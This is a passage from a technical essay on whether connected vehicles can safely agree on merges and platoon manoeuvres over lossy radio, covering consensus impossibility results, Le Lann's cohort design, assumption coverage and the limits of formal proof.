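Lee and Kim report that Bazzi and colleagues proposed making a vehicle give up its place in the grid after a fixed number of messages, regardless of the keep probability. This gives a worst-case bound on the length of a single repeated collision, which is one cause of silence. It does not bound the silence itself, because the vehicle may collide again in its new place.

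## Coordinating vehicles when messages are lost

Even if every message arrived within a known time, several vehicles could still act on conflicting plans. Suppose car Z is joining a motorway from a slip road, between two cars in the nearest lane, with P in front and Q behind. Q has to make room, and no other car may take the same space. Le Lann used a merge like this as an example in 2012. The manoeuvre takes 2 to 5 seconds, and the cars are moving into position for most of that time, so the messages should take well under half a second.

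### Why beacons do not coordinate a merge

Beacons give each car the positions and speeds of the others, but they carry no requests or replies. Z may plan to move into a space between P and Q just as a fourth car, Y, plans to enter the same space from the second lane. Even if every beacon arrives, neither car can detect the other's plan until the other begins to move, so they may still be heading for a collision.

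Lost beacons add to the problem. If Q accelerates at 2 m/s² for a second and Z misses Q's beacons, Z places Q 1 m too far back and underestimates Q's speed by 2 m/s. P may have received the same beacons and have a more accurate estimate. Le Lann objects that two neighbouring cars can therefore have quite different maps of the traffic, and that each then acts on its own calculation. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction* (2014) describes a similar problem in platoons, where all the vehicles may have to limit their acceleration because one of them has weak brakes. If the limit changes and one vehicle misses the message, it keeps to the old limit while the others follow the new one.

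Cars can also broadcast what they plan to do. ETSI now allows a beacon to include the sender's planned path about once a second. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) simulated coordinated lane changes on a six-lane highway. When cars predicted each other's movements from position and speed, 57% of the lane changes succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in denser traffic. When cars shared their intentions, 85% and 79% succeeded. These higher rates are close to a best case because the simulator gave each car almost perfect knowledge of what nearby cars would do. Most of the failures were abandoned lane changes, not crashes. Sharing intentions still doesn't ensure that cars agree on a plan, since two cars could simultaneously announce that they will use the same space.

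### The two-generals problem

To agree on the merge, Z and Q must both go ahead or both call it off. Computer scientists call this consensus. The best-known limit on it is the two-generals problem, in which two armies must attack together but the enemy may capture any messenger. Schmid, Weiss and Keidar, in *Impossibility Results and Lower Bounds for Consensus under Link Failures*, trace the result to a 1978 paper by Jim Gray on databases and state its assumptions exactly. Applied to the merge, they are:

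- Z and Q exchange messages in perfectly timed rounds, and neither breaks down.
- The link can lose any number of messages.
- Both cars follow fixed programs that make no random choices.

The programs must make both cars reach the same decision within a finite number of rounds. The cars must go ahead with the merge if both want it and every message arrives, and must not if neither wants it. No pair of programs can guarantee all of this.

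To see why, suppose that a pair of programs could ensure that two cars, Z and Q, always agree on whether to merge, even when messages are lost. When both cars plan to merge and every message arrives, they go ahead. If the last message, say from Z to Q, is lost, Z cannot detect the loss and still goes ahead, so Q must too. The same argument applies to each earlier message in turn, so both cars go ahead even when no messages arrive. Now suppose that Q had not planned to merge. Z still receives no messages, so it goes ahead, and Q must too. If Z had not planned to merge either, Q would still receive no messages and go ahead, so both cars would merge even though neither had planned to.

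Adding another acknowledgement does not help, because it becomes the new last message. But the proof assumes that the link can lose any number of messages. If the link never loses more than two copies in a row, sending three copies is enough. Schmid and colleagues also show that larger groups can agree even when many links fail in every round, as long as few enough of each member's incoming and outgoing links fail at once.

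### Late messages and moving losses

A second theorem concerns messages that are late instead of lost. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) assumes that at most one computer stops and that every message eventually arrives intact, with no limit on how long it takes. The computers have no synchronised clocks and cannot use time-outs, so they cannot tell a stopped computer from a slow one.

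Under these assumptions, any fixed program that can reach either decision, but never both in the same run, may run forever without deciding. The proof starts from a situation where both outcomes are still possible and shows that a badly timed delay can always keep both possible. The theorem does not imply that this will happen often. Fischer and colleagues write that such problems may be solvable in practice, with better assumptions about timing or a program that finishes with probability 1. They also cite a private communication from Le Lann about the database version of the problem, so Le Lann has known this field since its early days.

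Cars have clocks and can use time-outs, so the 1985 theorem does not directly apply to them. But when Q doesn't answer, Z cannot tell from a time-out whether Q's radio has failed or its answer is waiting for the channel. Z is safe if it treats silence as a refusal, but may not be if it takes it as consent.

Santoro and Widmayer (2007), in *Agreement in synchronous networks with ubiquitous faults*, assume much better conditions. All the computers share a clock and keep working, and each message arrives at the next tick or not at all, but the losses can affect different links at every tick. If Z, P and Q can all hear one another, they send six messages per tick, and they can always agree if at most one is lost per tick. If Z's request fails to reach Q, P still receives it, and Z and P both send it to Q at the next tick, when at most one of the two copies can be lost.

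With two losses at every tick, no fixed program can guarantee that all three cars agree, because two losses are enough to silence one car completely, and it can be a different car each time. In general, Santoro and Widmayer show that agreement is possible if fewer messages are lost per tick than the number of links that must be cut to split the network. Agreement is impossible, even among a bare working majority, once the losses per tick equal the largest number of neighbours any member has.

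When vehicles travel in single file and talk only to their neighbours, as in Le Lann's cohort, cutting one link splits the line, so the theorem guarantees agreement only if no messages are lost. With two losses per tick, not even four cars out of five can agree reliably.

Moniz, Neves and colleagues, in *Randomization Can Be a Healer*, apply this limit to wireless networks and use random choices to get round it. Such randomised programs typically reach agreement eventually with probability 1, but not by a fixed deadline, and Z needs an agreement before it reaches the end of the slip road.

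### Do the theorems count against V2X?

In 2019 Le Lann wrote that some V2X functions "violate well-known impossibility results". The criticism is fair when designers promise that cars will always agree by a deadline over a radio that can lose any number of messages, because those results rule out such a guarantee. It does not apply to collision warnings, which require no agreement, or to cooperative adaptive cruise control, which needs recent data from the car ahead but no joint decision.

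One of Le Lann's appeals to the theorems also seems to be wrong. A garbled sentence in a 2017 appendix probably means that vehicles cannot coordinate if fewer than two thirds of them receive a broadcast. None of the three theorems above contains that threshold, and Le Lann's own 2012 merge protocol is designed to work when only a third of the vehicles receive each broadcast.

### A merge that is safe without guaranteed agreement

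The two-generals theorem rules out a guarantee that Z and Q always decide the same thing. A safe merge needs less than that, because only one kind of disagreement is dangerous, namely Z moving over while Q is not leaving room. The following rules prevent it:

1. Z asks Q for a space.
2. Q drops back until the space is large enough, then promises to keep it open until a stated time.
3. Z moves only if it has received the promise, its sensors show that the space is clear, and it can finish before the time runs out.
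4. Q keeps the space open until then, whatever messages it receives or misses.

| Message that never arrives | What Z does | What Q does |
|---|---|---|
| Z's request | waits and asks again | drives on as before |
| Q's promise | waits and asks again | holds an empty space until the time runs out |
| Z's report that it has merged | drives on in the lane | holds the space until the time runs out, then follows Z normally |

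In the second row, the cars disagree about whether the merge is happening, but this only slows down Q and the traffic behind it. No number of lost messages can make Z move without a promise. The argument assumes that the clocks agree, Z's sensors work and Q keeps its promise.

Z also needs a fallback if no promise comes. Suppose it is travelling at 90 km/h with 250 m of slip road left. Braking gently at 3 m/s², it needs 104 m to stop, so it can continue at the same speed for another 146 m, or 5.8 seconds, before it must brake. At ten requests a second, that allows 58 attempts. If they all fail, Z stops at the end of the slip road. Stopping there is inconvenient and carries some risk from cars behind, but it keeps Z from driving into Q.

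### When the cars are too close to lose the link

The rules are safe only if the cars can avoid a collision without the radio once Z has moved over. At 100 km/h, a car that takes half a second to respond using its sensors needs a 14 m gap to the car ahead, if all the brakes are equally good. Z is 5 m long and needs that gap both in front and behind, so the space between P and Q should be about 33 m before Z enters it. The link can then fail halfway through the lane change without putting anyone in danger.

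A platoon that keeps 5 m gaps would open only 15 m for a joining car. Suppose the link fails just after Z joins and Z brakes at 8 m/s². Q's radar responds half a second later and Q brakes equally hard, but one second after that it hits Z at a relative speed of 14 km/h. The impact itself may not kill anyone at that relative speed, but both cars are still travelling at more than 55 km/h and could be knocked off course.

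If Z does not brake, Q can use the time to drop back. By slowing at 2 m/s², it reaches a speed and distance at which radar is sufficient after about one second. If it also takes 0.3 seconds to notice that the link has failed, it is exposed for 1.3 seconds. Suppose that the link fails once in 100 hours and the car ahead brakes hard once in 100 hours, independently. The two then coincide at a rate of:

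1/100 × 1/100 × 1.3/3,600 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

That rate is more than three times the 10⁻⁸ per hour allowed for late braking in the earlier example. The true rate could be much higher, because links are most likely to fail when many cars brake at once.

### How a cohort agrees

Le Lann's cohort avoids the impossibility results by limiting the number of lost messages. Its members are ranked from the front, starting with 1. A car that catches up with the last member, of rank n, asks to join and takes rank n + 1 if that member accepts. Otherwise, it stays back or overtakes. When a car joins in the middle, the rank of every car behind it increases by 1.

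Members of a cohort acknowledge each message from one neighbour and pass it on to the other. Neighbours also exchange regular test messages to detect failed links. When a link fails, the cohort must split, and the rear part drops back until it could stop without hitting the car ahead, even if that car stopped instantly. The algorithms can assume that links within a cohort work, because cars whose link has failed are no longer meant to be in the same cohort.

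With SWIFT, a message reaches all five cars of a cohort at 180 km/h within 48 ms, or 2.4 m of travel, even if each of the four links loses one message. Agreement is harder because members may make conflicting proposals, for example to speed up and to let a car in. Le Lann's algorithm, Eligo, applies the same rule to the proposals in every car, so all the cars reach the same decision. If p members make proposals, every car knows the decision, and knows that the others know it, within:

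2hθ {1 + p + 2[f + (n − 1)/h]}

Here n is the number of cars and f the number of losses, with h = 4 and θ = 1 ms as before. For the same five cars and four losses, with one proposer, the result is:

8 × (1 + 1 + 2 × (4 + 1)) = 96 ms, or 4.8 m of travel

This is well within the 14 m that the Bounded Move requirements allow for agreement. The five cars would still meet that limit with three losses on every link (11.2 m), but not with four (14.4 m).

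When a link exceeds its allowance, the formulas no longer apply. Suppose the cohort decides to slow down, but the link between the second and third cars fails before the decision gets through. The first two cars slow down, but the other three don't receive the decision. The third car detects that messages have stopped and drops back, but until it has dropped back, it depends on its radar and its gap. In the 2012 version of the design, cars kept gaps of about 3 m, plus less than 1 m in case the radar failed. At 100 km/h, 4 m leaves 0.14 seconds to start braking. A cohort is therefore exposed in the same way as any other close platoon, although its radios can detect a broken link sooner.

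The merge is harder because Z is not yet a member of the cohort. LHandshake, Le Lann's algorithm for agreement between lanes, takes 2σ longer than agreement within the cohort, where σ is the longest time a message takes to reach the next lane. If the five cars above need 96 ms to agree, σ can be at most 92 ms for the merge to meet the 14 m limit at 180 km/h. Existing radio standards put no upper limit on σ.

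In Zebra, Le Lann's 2012 protocol for the merge, Z broadcasts a request, suitable cars reply, and Z names P and Q. Up to two thirds of the receivers may miss each broadcast, and they may be the same cars every time, so the cars that received it pass it to the others over the short-range links. Le Lann calculates a worst-case time for the exchange of 63 to 180 ms, depending on how busy the channel is. A car at 108 km/h travels 1.9 to 5.4 m in that time.

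That calculation assumes a channel access protocol with a maximum delay, which Le Lann left to later papers. Z also gets no confirmation that its last message arrived, and relies on the assumption that at least a third of the receivers received it. If a lorry blocked the signal to all of them, Z would wrongly treat Q as making room, and its sensors would have to detect the mistake.

### Proofs about platoons

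Le Lann's contrast between robotics and V2X leaves out several proofs about vehicles that cooperate by radio. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verifies the program that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves a platoon. To join, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the car behind the chosen position to open a gap of about 17 m, waits until it has done so, and then sends its agreement. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane manually, and automatic control then takes over.

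The researchers used model checking, in which a computer explores every state a model can reach, to prove that a vehicle never starts to change lane unless its program has recorded that the leader agreed. The same precaution protects Z, and it holds even if the leader's message never arrives. Checking the actual program, not just a description of it, took about 12 hours. Checking a simpler timed model of a leader and three followers took less than three seconds. It showed that the leader never agrees before the space is open, and that a successful join takes 50 to 90 seconds.

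The proofs cover the vehicles' decisions but not their motion. Kamali and colleagues left the steering and speed controllers to other methods, and the timed model assumes that vehicles always open the space on time. They also left out the procedures for coping with late messages and for dissolving the platoon when delays become too long, because including them made the program too large for the model checker. An assessor worried about radio failure would most want to see those procedures verified. The 17 m space is also a concern, because a car 5 m long in the middle of it has 6 m on each side, less than half of what sensors alone would need at 100 km/h under the assumptions above.

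*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) added the vehicles' positions on the road to the same platoon model. FORESEEN's *Deliverable D4.1* (2025) applies model checking to records of simulated platoons to detect attacks. It builds its models from particular simulated drives, so the results do not extend to every drive a platoon might make.

Control engineers have also proved theorems about string stability, the property that a disturbance does not grow as it passes down a line of vehicles. Suppose the leader's speed fluctuates by 1 m/s. If each follower reproduces 95% of the fluctuation in the speed of the vehicle ahead, the tenth follower's speed fluctuates by 0.6 m/s. At 105%, the tenth follower's speed fluctuates by 1.6 m/s, and in a long enough line the gap between some vehicle and the one ahead will close completely.

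In a standard case, each vehicle receives the acceleration command of the vehicle ahead by radio and follows it smoothly with a time gap of T seconds. If the vehicles are identical and the messages arrive instantly, each one reproduces this fraction of a wobble with frequency ω:

1 / √(1 + T²ω²)

The fraction is always below 1, so the line is string stable however short the time gap. With radio delay, however, the vehicles need a longer time gap to keep the fraction below 1. If messages stop arriving, the controller has to rely on its sensors alone, which usually requires an even longer gap. Many of these theorems assume a perfect link or a fixed delay, so Le Lann's complaint about ignoring lost messages is justified here. String stability also does not rule out collisions, because the formula describes vehicles that respond in proportion to a disturbance, which they can no longer do once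 their brakes are at the limit.

### Negotiating a manoeuvre

In 2019 Le Lann wrote that V2X had no way for vehicles to agree explicitly. SAE now has a standard for negotiating manoeuvres, and Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, have built and simulated a version of it. Applied to Z and Q, it works as follows:

1. Z sends a request every 100 ms and gives up if Q has not accepted within a second.
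2. If Q accepts, it replies every 100 ms until Z confirms or the second is over.
3. After the confirmation, Q slows at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed. If P's speed is constant, this adds 9 m to the space in five seconds.
4. Z changes lane when the space is large enough and it judges the move to be safe.
5. Both cars return to ordinary driving when the manoeuvre is complete or the time runs out, at most eight seconds after the start.

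The two-generals problem arises in step 3. If all of Z's confirmations are lost, Z still treats the merge as agreed, but Q has abandoned it. This is harmless because the space never opens and Z does not move. Q's next ordinary message indicates to Z that the negotiation is over.

Silence from Q needs more care once the manoeuvre is under way. Z abandons the manoeuvre if Q sends a different kind of message or the time runs out, but not if Q's messages simply stop, so Z might change lane several seconds after it last heard from Q. That can still be safe if Z checks the space with its own sensors just before moving, so an assessor should find out what information the check uses.

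The 2026 version also lets Z cancel when it no longer has a reason to change lane. If the cancellation is lost, Q keeps the space open until the time runs out. In the simulations, cancelling roughly halved the average time that cars spent on unsuccessful manoeuvres.

*Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) uses a central planner for junctions and merges. The planner gives each car an earliest time to enter a shared stretch of road and a latest time to leave it. Cars from different directions cannot collide there if their times do not overlap and every car keeps to its own. If any car rejects its times, the planner cancels the manoeuvre for everyone and starts again. The cancellation message can also be lost, so a safe planner must not give a car's old times to others while that car may still be using them. The planner runs on a roadside or network computer,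 which Le Lann's principles would not allow for a life-critical function.

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues evaluated their protocol by simulation, without a proof, and their simulations provide little evidence about lost messages. They report that negotiations almost never failed in the 2025 study, partly because few messages were lost and partly because no car could start a manoeuvre within 500 m of another one in progress. The 2026 study has the same rule. In the denser traffic of the 2025 study, the road within 500 m ahead of and behind a car holds about 150 vehicles, and only one pair of them could negotiate at a time. On a busy slip road, several cars may need to merge at once, and their requests would compete for the same channel.

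## Checking the assumptions behind a proof

The proofs in the last three sections rest on assumptions about brakes, sensors, radio links and other vehicles. An assessor can accept all the mathematics and still not know how often a real car will meet conditions that the proof does not cover. Finding out takes four steps:

1. List the assumptions, including any that the designer left unstated.
2. Estimate how often each one fails on the road.
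3. Work out what happens when it fails.
4. Decide how the vehicle will detect the failure, and what it will do then.

Checking assumptions is a substantial job in a large project. NASA's *Assumption Management in Complex Human Spaceflight* (2026) covers this work for the Artemis programme of flights to the Moon.

### How assumptions limit a proof

The French computer scientist David Powell introduced assumption coverage, the probability that a design's assumption holds in operation, in 1992. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, relates it to the probability that a system has some property, such as safety:

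P(safe) = P(safe, if the assumptions hold) × coverage + ε

Here ε is the probability that the assumptions fail and the system stays safe anyway. A proof raises the first factor to 1 but does not change the coverage. If the assumptions hold on 99.9% of trips and nobody has studied the rest, the proof supports a claim of safety on 99.9% of trips. Kopetz (2004) likewise notes that assumption coverage limits the dependability of even a perfect fault-tolerant design.

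Designers can often choose between a convenient assumption and a more cautious one. Powell considers a group of identical computers on a 10-hour mission, each of which fails once in five years on average. If a failed computer always stops cleanly, two computers can survive one failure, and three can survive two. If a failed computer may also send wrong or contradictory messages, it takes four computers to survive one failure. The next table is calculated from these figures.

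| Share of failures that are clean stops | Two computers, designed for clean stops | Three computers, designed for clean stops | Four computers, designed for any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 460 failures per 100 million missions | 680 | 31 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| 100% | 5 | 0.001 | 31 |

At 99% coverage, adding a third computer makes the system less reliable, because it adds another machine that can fail in a way the design does not handle. The cautious design is the best of the three at 99% but the worst at 99.99%, so an engineer can't choose well without estimating the coverage.

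*Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees* (Latronico, Miner and Koopman, 2004) estimates how likely the assumption behind a real design's proofs is to fail. SPIDER is a fault-tolerant computer system for aerospace, and its group membership service tracks which computers are still working. The proofs hold as long as the faults stay within a stated maximum. Across 12,600 modelled configurations, the probability of exceeding that maximum during a one-hour mission ranged from less than 10⁻¹¹ to more than 10⁻³. Although the same proofs apply to both, the best configurations would easily meet aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, while the worst would miss it by a factor of a million.

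Without figures like these, designers tend to rely on judgment. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll warns that they call a failure "not credible" even though it can happen far more often than the requirements allow.

### Testing "theoretical absolute safety"

Le Lann's cohort suits the procedure because the 2019 report uses Powell's concept and states many of its assumptions. "Theoretical absolute safety" rules out only deaths and severe injuries, so cars may still collide at low relative speed. Le Lann leaves authorities and insurers to decide how low that speed must be.

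Every car in a cohort has a certified braking level, from 4 to 9 m/s² in steps of 1. When the car ahead has the better brakes, the smallest gap is:

λv + c + (1/b − 1/B) v²/2

- v is the speed of both cars.
- λ (lambda) is the follower's reaction time.
- c is the gap left after both cars have stopped.
- b and B are the braking levels of the follower and the car ahead.

If the follower's brakes are equal or better, only the first two terms remain. Le Lann's example uses a reaction time of 27 ms and a final gap of 1.2 m, so two cars with equal brakes need a 2 m gap at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A car that brakes at 4 m/s² behind one that brakes at 9 m/s² needs another 62.5 m because its braking distance is longer, or 64.5 m in all.

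Suppose the follower's braking deceleration is 1 m/s² below its certified level. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Le Lann's formulas.

| Certified braking at 30 m/s | Gap | Relative speed at contact | Gap needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 behind 9 | 2 m | 7 km/h | 8.3 m |
| 4 behind 4 | 2 m | 7 km/h | 39.5 m |
| 4 behind 5 | 24.5 m | 36 km/h | 62 m |
| 4 behind 9 | 64.5 m | 53 km/h | 102 m |

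Cars with equal brakes touch after about two seconds, before much difference in speed has built up. A 7 km/h bump would normally cause only minor damage, but both cars are still travelling at 50 to 80 km/h, so they have to stay in lane afterwards.

The car with weak brakes behind a car with strong ones is in much more danger. The car ahead has already stopped when the follower hits it at 53 km/h, which could kill or severely injure someone. With a smaller error, where the follower brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead of 4, it still hits at 37 km/h, and a shortfall of just over 1% is enough for the cars to touch.

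Le Lann's stricter formula, which gives the gaps in the last column, covers this error. It subtracts 1 m/s² from the follower's braking level, because a car certified at 9, for example, may have measured anything above 8. But the 2019 report uses the nominal formula to calculate how much road space cohorts save. In its best case, 17 cars that all brake at 4 m/s² need 32 m for the gaps between them. Ordinary strings of cars need 1,032 m, because each driver has to assume that the car ahead brakes at 9, so the saving is 97%. Applying the stricter formula to both raises the totals to 632 m and 1,632 m and cuts the saving to 61%. The 97% is defensible only if regulators accept occasional bumps at 7 km/h.

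The next step is to estimate how often the braking assumption fails. For illustration, suppose that one car in 1,000 brakes at least 1 m/s² below its level, and that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can once in 100 hours. For a follower with weak brakes behind a car with strong ones, dangerous collisions then occur at an average rate of:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is 1,000 times the 10⁻⁸ per hour allowed for late braking in the earlier example. To meet that target, no more than one car in a million could have such weak brakes. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million brake tests on randomly chosen cars, with no failures.

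Other assumptions are easier to miss. Le Lann's formula leaves out the time that brakes take to build up force. This is harmless if both cars' brakes take equally long, but if the follower's take a tenth of a second longer, the follower travels an extra 3 m, which is more than the gap between cars with equal brakes. The cars would collide at a relative speed of about 4 km/h.

Le Lann also assumes that no car in a cohort stops instantly. A fallen tree or a rockfall could stop the leader in almost no distance, and a follower 2 m behind would then hit it at about 107 km/h. Le Lann considers such events vanishingly rare and allows for them only in the gaps between cohorts. But a rate of just one per million hours of cohort driving would alone be 100 times the 10⁻⁸ target. An assessor can check accident records to see how rare such obstacles are, and this matters more to the passengers than the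 last few milliseconds of radio delay.

### Certificates and worn tyres

A following car learns the braking level of the car ahead from a digital certificate. In Le Lann's design, independent organisations measure each model's brakes under standard conditions, and every car stores its level in a tamper-proof device at registration. Le Lann calls the levels unfalsifiable, but a car with a genuine certificate may no longer be able to brake as hard as the certificate states.

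As Le Lann acknowledges, real braking depends on tyre wear, load, slope, weather and the road surface. The allowance of 1 m/s² in the stricter formula covers none of this, because all of it is needed to cover the width of each level. A car that measured 8.1 m/s² with new tyres would receive level 9. If worn tyres then reduced its braking by 1 m/s², it would brake at 7.1 m/s², which is 1.9 m/s² below its level. The lowest level is even less informative, because Le Lann defines it to include every car that brakes at 4 m/s² or less.

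Le Lann suggests that each car's computer estimate its current braking ability, perhaps using machine learning, and report it when the car requests to join a cohort. The members could also agree on how slippery the road is. These measures are sensible, but they replace an independent body's measurement with a car's estimate of its own brakes. They also make safety depend partly on learned estimates, although Le Lann denies machine learning a central role in safety in the same report. He accepts that the word "theoretical" has to stay until someone shows that errors in these estimates lead only to harmless collisions.

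### Trusting the other vehicles

A digital signature shows which vehicle sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but the contents can still be false. Le Lann uses this point against V2X, arguing that a car with valid credentials could report the wrong braking power and that checking the signature would not reveal it.

The cohort's certificates are an improvement here because the sender does not choose the braking level in them. But a car's report on its current tyres and load has the same weakness as the V2X message. Le Lann dismisses deliberately false reports as "irrational" because the liar would probably be in the resulting crash, but this argument covers only people who decide to lie. In the 2018 paper, Le Lann grants that malware can make an honest owner's car behave like an irrational attacker. A faulty sensor can also make a car wrongly report good brakes.

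To cope with bad messages, Le Lann assumes that at most one of any three consecutive cars is faulty or malicious. Each message reaches the two nearest cars in each direction, so a car can compare the copies it receives from two neighbours. If only one of the three can be bad, two matching copies must be correct. Le Lann says designers could allow for more bad cars, such as two in any five, at a higher cost.

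The coverage of this assumption depends on whether cars go wrong separately or together. A cohort of nine cars contains 15 pairs that are close enough to break the rule. If one car in 1,000 is bad, independently of the others, the probability that a cohort breaks it is about:

15 × (1/1,000)² = 15 in a million

With 100,000 such cohorts on the road, one or two would be breaking the rule at any moment. If a faulty software update affects a tenth of all cars, the probability that a given cohort breaks the rule rises to about 12%. If all nine cars in a cohort are of the affected model, the assumption is certain to fail. Le Lann's policy of grouping similar cars to keep the gaps short makes such a cohort more likely.

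Connected vehicles outside cohorts face a similar problem. Liu, Luo and colleagues point out in *Waving the Double-Edged Sword* that a compromised vehicle or roadside unit can share false information, such as a report of a nonexistent pedestrian, and cause needless emergency braking. They propose that every vehicle remain responsible for avoiding collisions even when the radio channel or the roadside equipment is unavailable. This is realistic for a car with a 14 m gap, but a car with a 2 m gap has little time to check a message against its own sensors before it has to act.

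### Monitoring assumptions on the road

A vehicle can stay safe when an assumption fails if it detects the failure early enough. For example, a cohort splits at a failed radio link. Each car in a cohort also has a separate module, with its own battery, that compares the car's behaviour with a set of rules and stops the car after too many violations.

Weak brakes are harder to detect. A driver who normally brakes at 2 or 3 m/s² learns little about whether the car can still reach 9 m/s². Occasional workshop tests would not be enough. Suppose that a car's brakes fall below the assumed level once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that a mechanic tests them every 1,000 hours. Weak brakes then go unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so about 5% of cars on the road have them at any time. To reduce this to the one in a million calculated above, the mechanic would have to test the brakes every 72 seconds.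 Only continuous estimation by the car itself could come close to that. The alternative is to keep a gap long enough that weak brakes do not matter.

Monitoring is more promising for software that is slow or uncertain. *Why are we still far from safe and secure autonomous vehicles?* (Esteves-Veríssimo, 2026) describes a design called Savvy, in which a small, trusted controller estimates how long the car has before it reaches a hazard. The learned software must deliver a decision within that time, even if the decision is rougher than usual. If it does not, the small controller takes over and brings the car to a safe state without waiting for the driver to respond. Engineers then no longer have to assume that the learned software is always on time, but they still have to assume that the small controller is correct, that it estimates the time to the hazard well, and that the brakes work.

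### When verified systems fail

Distributed systems show where the assumptions behind a proof tend to fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, many of them serious. Some crashed servers, others gave users wrong results, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were meant to provide.

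Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols and found none there. Faria (2017) drew attention to this in a mailing-list discussion, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The bugs they did find were in the specifications, the supporting tools and the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified program to the rest of the computer. MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, mention a specification that may be too weak because it does not settle whether the system carries out each request at most once. A program can satisfy such a specification and still process the same payment twice.

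The proofs worked where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues contrast the verified protocols with those of unverified systems, in which people had found many bugs. Jones (2017) objected in the same discussion that researchers should instead ask which method produces the most reliable software for the same money. The objection is fair, but the study was not designed to answer it.

Wi-Fi security provides a case closer to vehicle radio. Researchers had proved that the WPA2 handshake, the exchange with which a device joins a protected network, keeps its encryption key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could read some traffic without learning the key. The proofs were correct, but they did not cover the step in which a device starts to use the key, where the flaw was. Ordinary use had not revealed the flaw either, although millions of people had used WPA2 for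 more than a decade.

Proof can also find what other methods have missed. ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues later stress-tested, had already been tested in very large numbers of simulated encounters when Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues analysed it in 2015. They used KeYmaera to prove the conditions under which an instruction to climb or descend keeps two aircraft apart, then found cases where the real system's advice conflicted with these conditions. The theorem rests on assumptions about how quickly pilots respond and how the other aircraft flies, so each conflict was a reason to investigate but did not prove that a collision would happen.

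### An older dispute about proof

Computer scientists have argued for decades about how much a proof shows about a working program. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result elsewhere. They argued that proofs about programs would not gain the same trust, because they are so long and dull that hardly anyone would read them. Computer checking has largely answered this objection, because a small, well-tested program can check every step of a proof that nobody wants to read. People still have to read the statement it proves.

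The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. A proof is about an abstract program, but a running program is a physical process in a machine that can overheat or wear out, so no proof can guarantee what the machine will do. This is true, and better proof checking won't change it. Engineers can still use the proof without such a guarantee if they have good evidence that the machine behaves as the model assumes. Assumption coverage is a way of stating how good that evidence has to be.

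Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, put a number on the possibility that a proof is wrong. They consider a system with two channels, which misses a deadline only if both channels miss it. One channel does everything the system needs and has a failure rate that engineers have measured. The other contains only the critical functions, and is simple enough for engineers to argue that it never misses a deadline. If the tested channel fails once in 1,000 hours and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the proof does not hold for the simple one, the failure rate of the system is at most:

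1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two versions of a program to find how often both fail, because the versions may fail on the same inputs, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The multiplication is valid here because the simple channel is either perfect or not, whatever the tested channel does. The calculation pessimistically assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the tested one does.

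The result is an average over the engineer's uncertainty, which applies to the whole fleet at once. There is a 99.9% chance that no car ever misses a deadline, and a 0.1% chance that every car could miss one as often as once in 1,000 hours. Burns and Littlewood also assume that the deadlines themselves are right. If the two cars on the motorway need a warning within 0.3 seconds but the specification allows 0.5, both channels can meet their deadline every time and the cars will still collide.

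### What proof costs

Until recently, the main practical argument against proof was the effort it took. The proof of the seL4 operating-system core was about 20 times as long as the code. Verdi's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement, had about 1,000 lines of implementation and needed 30,000 lines of proof for one safety property alone, according to slides from the University of Washington. With proofs this long, developers could manage to verify a small core and had good reason not to change it afterwards.

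AI has quickly reduced the work needed to write computer-checked proofs. In September 2025 Math Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had completed a computer-checked proof of the strong prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof took three weeks and runs to about 25,000 lines in the proof language Lean. Mathematicians had worked on the same task for 18 months and finished only part of it. In 2026 AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs of results that nobody had proved before. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote it.

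This weakens the excuse that proof is too expensive for vehicle software. Developers could repeat a proof after every update, which would help because road mileage from an old release is weak evidence about a new one. They could also try to prove the same theorem under weaker assumptions, such as allowing three lost messages in a row instead of two, and find where it stops being true.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. A cohort designer might ask for a proof that the cars never touch, or that they never touch at more than 10 km/h, and the two requirements lead to different gaps between cars. Someone also has to read the formal statement carefully, because if its assumptions contradict each other, a proof checker will accept a proof of anything, including that the cars never collide. This would happen, for instance, if the statement assumed that the same brakes deliver at least 9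 m/s² and at most 8 m/s².

The code in the car must also match the verified design. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that when imperfect programmers, human or AI, turn a verified design into working software, the result is only as sound as their assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this argument, but the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support it. AI can also help by proving properties of the code itself, not just the design.

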